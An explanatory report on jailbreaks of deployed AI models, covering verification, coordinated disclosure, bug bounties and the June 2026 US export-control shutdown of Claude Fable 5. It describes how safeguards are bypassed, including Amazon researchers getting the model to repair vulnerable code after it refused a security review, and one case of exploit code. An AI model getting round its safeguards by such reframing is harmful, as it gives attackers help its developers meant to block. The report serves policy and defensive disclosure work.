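# Responding to reported jailbreaks of deployed AI models: verification, disclosure, public communication and false claims

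## What a jailbreak is and why a report of one is hard to handle

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the developer meant to block. Most of the models involved are large language models, which write text or computer code on request and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all requests are harmless, but the knowledge that lets a model repair a program or explain a chemical reaction could also help someone break into a network or make a weapon, so developers try to block that kind of help. Security researchers, hobbyists and criminals all look for ways around the safeguards. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to work out whether the report is true and how much it matters, sometimes while a government is asking the same questions. In June 2026, a dispute over one such report led to a US government order under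 which Anthropic took its new model Claude Fable 5 offline, three days after launch.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

Safeguards are the measures that keep a deployed model from giving harmful help. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, by the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026), describes the two main ones. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and they filter what goes into it and what comes out. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous. Developers also use access rules and monitoring. They may offer their least restricted model only to vetted customers, and may search past conversations for patterns of misuse.

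A classifier will block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and its developer has to choose which mistake it makes more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. These requests make up the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and expected the extra refusals to frustrate people.

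The margin complicates the word "jailbreak". Suppose a prompt gets past the classifier and the model does something inside the margin, such as a routine check of a program for security bugs. This is a jailbreak by the usual definition because the developer meant to block it, though only as a precaution. Anthropic calls such cases minor jailbreaks. At the end of June 2026 it put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to then in this category, which is the company's judgement of its own product.

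Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a chatbot for its readers and has blocked it from naming murderers, reproducing whole chapters and discussing unreleased books. One reader finds an odd wording that gets the chatbot to name the murderer in one novel but doesn't work for any other request. This is a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. Another reader finds a paragraph that gets past all three blocks when pasted above any question. This is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests. A real universal jailbreak circulated in the early days of ChatGPT. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the same text worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content.

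The definition of "universal" leaves unclear how wide a range of requests a jailbreak must cover. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and their safeguards, found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it worked on every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied. That makes it universal within one subject, and CNAS would grade it below a jailbreak that also worked in another, such as biology. Someone who hears only that a model has "a universal jailbreak" therefore doesn't know which kinds of requests it unblocks.

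### Why every current model has jailbreaks

A language model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the example of a model that tells cats from dogs by how pointy their ears are and the shape of their pupils. Training places a boundary between the two groups on a chart, and the model classifies a new animal by which side it lands on. Requests to a language model vary in far more than two ways, but the principle is the same. The boundary is an approximation based on a finite set of examples, so some dangerous requests worded unlike anything in training land on the permitted side. Developers can move the boundary by adding the failures they discover to the training data, but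 they can't collect every possible wording.

Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who specialises in such attacks, has said that the field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". That seems about right on the narrow question of making a single model impervious. In practice, developers get further by stacking safeguards, an approach called "defence in depth". ARI calculates that if each of five layers stops 90% of attacks and the layers fail independently, an attack has a 0.001% chance (0.1^5) of getting through all five.

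Assuming independence is optimistic, because attackers choose prompts that work, and a wording that confuses the model may also confuse a classifier that learned from similar text. Attackers can also keep trying. CNAS describes a test of Anthropic's defences that involved 198,000 attempts. If each attempt had one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, that many would produce about two successes on average. By January 2026 the testers had spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a first for the company, though they found narrower ones.

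Measurements from outside the companies support this. As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* recorded universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. The effort required had risen steeply for biological misuse, the best-defended subject. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Progress in other subjects was uneven, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break. The difficulty seemed to depend on how much work the developer had put into defences.

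Automated search has since made jailbreaks easier to find. The institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. By August 2026 researchers had also found one in its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Defences improved again with GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol, but it still did not refuse about one request in twelve. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and Rescorla doubts that even an equilibrium in which jailbreaking is hard will arrive soon, "if ever".

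Every developer's models can be jailbroken, so the existence of a jailbreak is not in itself an emergency. Its seriousness depends on what it gives attackers that they didn't already have. A model's willingness to answer is weak evidence of this because, as the UK AI Security Institute cautions, it doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Some jailbreaks are serious. The universal jailbreaks that the institute found drew out prohibited information that was almost as accurate as what a comparable model without safeguards would give, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Developers can't tell which reports are serious without investigating them.

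### What computer security already has to offer

Organisations that run computer systems have long had a routine for trouble. The current US guidance is by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 2012 predecessor showed a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Nelson and colleagues dropped the circle because incidents have become frequent and recovery can take months, so that lessons have to feed back at once. The stages themselves survive, and they carry over to AI models fairly directly:

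- **Prepare.** The developer decides in advance who may restrict or switch off a model, and writes playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for likely situations.
- **Detect.** Monitoring picks up a jailbreak, or a reporter does, meaning the person or organisation that tells someone about a suspected one. Staff then analyse it.
- **Respond.** The developer limits the damage and removes the cause.
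- **Recover.** Normal service returns.
- **Report.** The developer informs authorities, partners and users. This runs alongside detection, response and recovery and doesn't wait for them to finish.

Deciding what counts as an incident is difficult. The legal definition that Nelson and colleagues use includes any violation of an acceptable-use policy. Most developers' policies forbid users to probe for harmful outputs, so the definition, read literally, covers a curious student's single successful prompt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading developers share safety information, addressed the problem in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a month before the Fable 5 order. The Forum recommends formal reports to government only for events above a defined threshold, and voluntary sharing among developers for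 near misses and early warnings. It also points out that an organisation may have a mechanism for receiving reports but lack the capacity to act on them.

Incident response deals with events. For flaws that may not have been exploited yet, the software industry uses coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker first and publishes after an agreed period of silence, called the embargo. The historical model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, according to its own *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017).

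On 2 November 1988, a self-spreading program called the Morris worm clogged the early internet. Two scientists at the US defence research agency DARPA led an improvised response over 72 hours, while several universities analysed the program separately. *Computer Security*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. FIRST, the international association of response teams formed afterwards, describes the response as "isolated and uncoordinated", with duplicated work and conflicting fixes. Carnegie Mellon had a permanent response team by 14 November.

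In October 2000, CERT/CC announced its best-known rule, that it would publish flaws within 45 days whether or not a fix existed (Menke 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that deadline. Staff forward a report to the affected makers as soon as practical, tell them the publication date, and negotiate if the date causes trouble. CERT/CC usually publishes sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and it publishes later if the fix requires changes to a common standard. The published notice credits the reporter and includes the maker's statement even if the maker disagrees. The deadline is a compromise. Makers need time, but in CERT/CC's experience, researchers who see no responsible way to publish go public on their own to force a fix.

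### Where the analogy breaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt this system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have also argued that disclosure programmes could help with safeguard bypasses as they have with software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. There is a good case for borrowing the system, but researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, have warned that flaws in machine learning often differ fundamentally from software flaws. With jailbreaks, the differences affect almost every part of the system.

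A reported jailbreak can be hard to reproduce. A typical software flaw behaves the same way every time under the same conditions, but many AI models, as Rescorla notes, give different outputs when the same person enters the same prompt twice. A developer who tries a reported prompt ten times and gets ten refusals has therefore not shown that the reporter invented it. If a prompt works one time in twenty, all ten attempts will fail about 60% of the time. A fix may also lower a prompt's success rate without bringing it to zero.

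One technique may also work on several developers' models. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) described two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording across services, one on eight companies' services and the other on seven. The center had given most of the companies 50 days' warning, but X had only 17. The notice lists the responses of seven companies, six of which had sent no statement. AI developers each have to adjust their own safeguards, whereas software makers who share a faulty component can often all install the same repair. Publishing a jailbreak as soon as the fastest developer has fixed it therefore exposes the others.

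Fixing a jailbreak can also make the model less useful. A good software patch removes a flaw without otherwise changing the product, but a classifier that learns to block a jailbreak will usually also block some innocent requests that resemble it. When Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the model would turn away more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. A developer who fixes every minor jailbreak this way ends up with a safer model that is worse at ordinary work, so it can be reasonable to leave a trivial one alone. If a model's weights are public, meaning that anyone can download and run it, the developer can't repair the copies already in circulation.

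The biggest difference between jailbreaks and software bugs is that competent people may disagree about whether a jailbreak produced anything harmful. Software experts argue about severity too, but they can usually agree that the bug exists. Finding a security hole in a program, for example, is the first step of an attack, but it is also the daily work of the program's defenders. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in the week of its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. DeepSeek responded to the 2025 notice by saying that the model had invented the supposed internal details in the reporter's example, and that this was a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural flaw. The CERT Coordination Center itself rated the two techniques as low in severity on their own, but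 warned that their reach across so many services raised the risk.

A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak has to check whether the jailbreak is real, grade how serious it is, and contain and fix it. The developer also has to tell governments and other developers, a government has to decide whether to act, and someone has to explain the matter to the public. People can make false or exaggerated claims at any of these steps, and those who want to influence policy may have reason to do so.

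## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, a day after officials heard about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Most of the record comes from Anthropic's own posts, unnamed officials and a few outsiders with some knowledge of the evidence. These sources mostly agree on the dates but disagree about who refused what and whether the jailbreak was serious.

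### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the wide safety margin described earlier. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

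Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court over a contract. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had also threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown, because a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked the access without any such threat. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

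Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first members of Glasswing. The week Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers tested it, found a way past its safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. It is unclear why they were testing it. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

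Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. They said the officials suggested taking it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Financial Times report whose sources said Jassy spoke to officials on the Friday and raised the broader concern rather than anything specific to Anthropic.

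At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Axios doesn't name them or describe what they reported. Their calls would be strong corroboration if the companies had findings of their own, but would add almost nothing if they were only passing on what they had heard about Amazon's.

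An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the demand came in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, when the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic's executives argued the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same things. According to a Politico report summarised by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials were "unmoved" because they felt Amazon's findings were proof enough.

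Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg saw a copy of the order, and News Times carried its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country, so the requirement also covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

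The order was formally about foreigners, but in practice it was an order to withdraw the models, and Lutnick seems to have intended this. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the letter meant the model couldn't stay available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point". A US official later gave Axios much the same account of the call (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

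### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place.

It isn't clear what the government wanted at this stage. David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote over the weekend that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved". Yet Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. No developer could have met that demand, since every current model has jailbreaks. Axios described a jailbreak-proof model as one way out but noted that it might be impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the alternative might simply be a change of attitude by Anthropic.

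The government eventually accepted a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the reported technique in nearly all cases. Either officials dropped their demand for a perfect fix or press accounts overstated it.

A US official told Axios that Anthropic at first wanted to show that it had already resolved everything, but that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. Anthropic did not mention this in its post of 30 June, where it wrote that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are compatible, since safeguards can be strong overall and still let one technique through. But both reached the public second-hand, one from an unnamed official and the other from the company that CAISI was testing.

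On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", roughly the chance that the models would end up with the wrong people. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government was relying on control over who could use it. Such control was possible with a short list of vetted organisations but not with the general public.

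Lutnick formally withdrew the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as the law firm Spencer Fane records in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The same day, Anthropic announced new commitments to work with the government. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request. By her account, quoted by thezvi, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and added new code containing vulnerabilities they had planted. They gave this code to Fable 5, Mythos and Anthropic's weaker model Opus. Fable 5 refused to do a security review, but the models corrected the code when the researchers presented the same job as a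 repair. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the corrections.

A fix can help an attacker by revealing where the flaw was. Someone could give the model another organisation's program, compare the repaired version with the original to find the flaws, and then attack them. In Amazon's test, though, the flaws were already known or had been planted. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for all the security bugs, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

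Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had gone further than repairing vulnerabilities and had written code showing how one could be exploited. Security professionals call this a "proof of concept". Defenders use it to confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch works, but it is also a start on an attack. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that the company was worried about this ability. Anthropic had not mentioned it in its statement of 12 June, which described only the discovery of a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", so the public first heard about the most worrying part of the report from other people. The omission may not have changed the risk much, because Anthropic later found in tests that much weaker models could write the same code.

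By the usual definition there was a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused a task under one wording and in effect did it under another, though Anthropic places it inside the safety margin. Moussouris and thezvi both deny that there was a jailbreak, arguing that such a model is meant to repair code. Moussouris's reading has held up fairly well on the separate question of whether the jailbreak was harmful. Officials described her to Axios as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly, and thezvi had seen nobody argue that she hadn't.

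Many security professionals took her side. On 14 June Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. It had more than 40 signatories by that evening and nearly 150 within days, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do what Amazon had shown, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The hacker group AI Village, which helped draft the letter, was more willing to accept the government's premise. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) accepted that determined attackers can get past safeguards, as the group had itself demonstrated at public events, but pointed out that this is true of every language model.

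The letter is good evidence of how practitioners regard this kind of capability but weaker evidence about the particular jailbreak. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, and Anthropic had chosen her.

### Where the accounts conflict

Sacks gave the administration's most detailed public account in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks added, as quoted by the Miami Herald. The government then acted "reluctantly", according to the version of the post in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks also rejected Anthropic's view that the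 finding was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon must be serious. He introduced the post as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is less direct evidence than it sounds.

| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to release Fable 5 | Anthropic failed to "honor" a recent executive order on AI and security, officials told Axios | The government gave explicit approval, Anthropic told Axios; a source close to the company told Axios only that it did not object |
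| Warning before the order | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate | Officials raised no national security threat before giving the company 90 minutes |
| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| What the jailbreak gave an attacker | Access to the dangerous hacking abilities of Mythos | A few simple flaws that other public models can also find |
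| Evidence | Amazon's findings were proof enough | The government itself offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak |

Neither side has a strong case on permission. The executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. That arrangement didn't exist yet when Fable 5 came out, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have broken it. But people on Anthropic's side have variously said that the government approved the release and that it didn't object, which are different claims.

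The dispute over refusal may partly be about what counts as a refusal. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "this is not a real issue", which fits the arguments the company admits to making that afternoon. Anthropic also did not withdraw Fable 5 when asked. It may well have been willing to work on a fix while the model stayed up. An official who wanted the model down that day would call that a refusal, though the company would not. Another source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Even thezvi, who considers the finding trivial, thinks the company should have taken the model down while it argued.

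Although Anthropic complained about "verbal evidence", by the evening of 12 June it had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it had checked the results against other models. It did not have a written statement of the government's own case, so it was answering Amazon's paper and guessing that officials were relying on nothing more.

### What outsiders cannot check

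The government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, as Just Security observed at the time. Bloomberg published the text of the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible or why the restrictions were necessary, so Anthropic had to infer that the jailbreak was the reason.

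Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, gave the clearest on-the-record explanation of the order at a House hearing in July. Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. When members asked whether the export control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments.

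None of this shows what the evaluation covered. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. If those tests came before the order, and officials first heard of the jailbreak from Jassy's call, testers had about a day to run them. The tests may instead have come after the order, during the negotiations. Kessler may also have meant earlier work, because the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The decision would have a quite different basis in each case, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

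It is also uncertain whether the jailbreak was the only reason for the order. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were Fable 5's and Mythos 5's vetted users did not need a jailbreak. Semafor reported a suspicion inside the government that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique but, as Nolan notes, Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Given these details, the earlier threat of export controls and the NSA's reported lobbying, it is plausible that some officials already wanted to restrict the models and that Amazon's report gave them an opportunity. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with earlier disputes, and no public document settles the question.

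### Missing and disputed steps

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak and told the government at most a few days later. No rule set how long the developer should have to respond before officials were told, or what a report to officials had to contain. A chief executive described a technical finding to the Treasury secretary by phone, and other companies phoned other officials. Nobody is known to have collected the reports and checked whether they concerned the same flaw. The June executive order provides for a clearinghouse that might do this, but the government was still setting it up.

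No public evidence shows that government testers and Anthropic reproduced the jailbreak together before the order. They had no agreed scale for its severity, so either side could call it serious or minor without contradicting a standard. The 90-minute deadline made this worse because it left withdrawing the model as the only real option that Friday afternoon. Sacks described a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the model, but the fix that satisfied officials took more than two weeks.

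Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Lawfare explains that such a letter does not need the public notice and comment required for a new rule. Kessler testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not have to. It is unclear whether Commerce could lawfully use the letter this way, because people who prompt Fable 5 receive answers and never see the model's code or weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes this argument.

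The process for lifting the controls was just as informal. Lutnick's first letter told Anthropic how to apply for a licence and was to stay in force "until further notice", but the government did not publish a test that Fable 5 had to pass. Officials rejected one set of changes and accepted another without publicly explaining why. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the controls again "should circumstances change".

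## Receiving a report: channels, secrecy agreements and legal protection

Andy Jassy could phone the Treasury secretary about Amazon's finding, but most people who find a jailbreak have to start with a web form or an email address, and many don't know which one to use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts. It found that many AI researchers were unaware of the reporting channels OpenAI and Anthropic already offer, and that people often post jailbreaks on social media instead.

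### What a usable report contains

A developer who receives a report first has to make the same thing happen again. "Claude told me how to make a nerve agent" is little help with that, because Claude comes in several models, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details, and even the user's location, since laws vary. Most forms have a box only for the model's name. A usable report would contain:

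- the exact model and version, and the date and time, since a developer can change a classifier without renaming the model
- the type of account and how the reporter reached the model, because vetted customers may have fewer safeguards to begin with
- the full prompts, in order, including any earlier conversation
- the number of attempts and the number that worked
- the model's outputs, with dangerous details blacked out where necessary
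- who else knows, and whether the reporter plans to publish
- the reporter's interests, such as an employer, an investment or a hoped-for reward.

The number of attempts matters because "it worked" could mean one success in two hundred. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include a measure of how often the unwanted output appears. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of one kind of attack, in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's AI agent, only if the behaviour occurs at least half the time. That threshold would be too strict for jailbreaks, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking and needs to succeed only once.

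Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they prioritize reports partly by whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, but only the CERT Coordination Center's and Google's forms include a question about this. A reporter's interests affect how carefully the recipient should check a finding, though they don't determine whether it is true. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it a financial reason not to exaggerate, whereas a rival developer would have a financial reason to do so.

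Someone who reports a jailbreak may break the law by attaching the model's outputs as proof. If those outputs include sexual images of children, possessing them can be a crime whatever the motive. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this.

Long forms discourage people from reporting. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has 53 fields on its form, while OpenAI's security form has seven. The sensible compromise is to require very little at first and ask for the rest once a report looks serious.

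### Where a report can go

Software companies commonly run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. AI companies' bounty programs often don't mention AI. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 16% of vendors specified which AI problems they would accept, 44% didn't say, and 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive reports.

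Even the developers with the most active programmes exclude jailbreaks from their general ones. As of May 2026, Anthropic excludes them from its main bug bounty and gives finders an email address instead. OpenAI excluded them from the public safety bounty it launched in March 2026, giving the example of a prompt that makes a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. That is a fair reason to exclude those cases but not dangerous ones, for which OpenAI pointed to separate private programmes. Its ordinary bounty also pays more, and OpenAI raised the top payment to $172,000 in November, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

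The private programmes concern biological weapons. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, participants had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July and doubled the reward. In Anthropic's similar *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants receive a set of harmful questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic pays them according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

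Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the developers list only biology on their own pages. Someone who finds a jailbreak for chemical weapons may therefore have no bounty programme to apply to.

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for many companies, to receive reports of cyber jailbreaks in that model. Its terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, are much looser than those of the biological programmes.

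| Channel | Who can use it | Top reward | What the reporter may tell others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing about prompts, outputs or findings (terms of the GPT-5.5 round) |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they belong to it, unless Anthropic consents to more |
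| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | Unpaid | Other affected developers, and the public once Anthropic has agreed the timing |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure. The June order gave Anthropic a strong reason to show it could handle reports about hacking, and nothing comparable has happened in biology. That is plausible, but there is also a better reason. Security researchers have decades of experience in publishing flaws safely. Defenders can use what they publish to patch their systems, but nobody can patch the human body against a pathogen in the same way.

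Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak, which seems slightly too strong. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for this purpose, and researchers can also use the general mailbox. However, they have no assurance of a reply. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its main bug bounty within three business days, but jailbreaks are out of scope there, so it is unclear whether the promise covers them.

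As of August 2026, the other large developers offered less. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. Google has argued that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes must take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried the feedback tools and found that a user can press thumbs-down and label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe", or fill in a legal complaint, but that neither option has a place to describe the technique. Even if jailbreaks do take years to eliminate, Google might still need a way to hear about the worst ones quickly.

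SpaceXAI directs people to a safety mailbox. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. This is Barton-Cooper's own account, and staff may have read the message and fixed the problem without writing back. But someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing can't tell whether this happened, and so can't judge whether to warn somebody else.

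### What a secrecy agreement prevents

Both biological bounties require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep what they learn secret. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not reveal any jailbreak outside it without the company's express consent, even if the company has already fixed the jailbreak.

Suppose a participant finds a prompt that gets Claude to answer blocked biological questions, and the prompt also works on two competitors' models. Under a literal reading of the agreement, the participant needs Anthropic's permission before warning the competitors or a government institute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the rules on telling other developers legally ambiguous, which may be enough to keep a cautious person quiet. Anthropic is free to share or publish whatever participants submit. If the participant tells only Anthropic, the competitors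 will be warned only if Anthropic chooses to pass the report on, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

Anthropic takes almost the opposite position elsewhere. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its computer systems, encourages people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. In its main bug bounty, Anthropic says it will never try to restrict such reports, but it also asks researchers not to tell third parties about a flaw in its own services without written confirmation. A government is a third party, so if a similar rule had applied to Amazon's researchers in June, Jassy would have needed Anthropic's agreement before speaking to the White House. It isn't clear what terms the researchers were working under.

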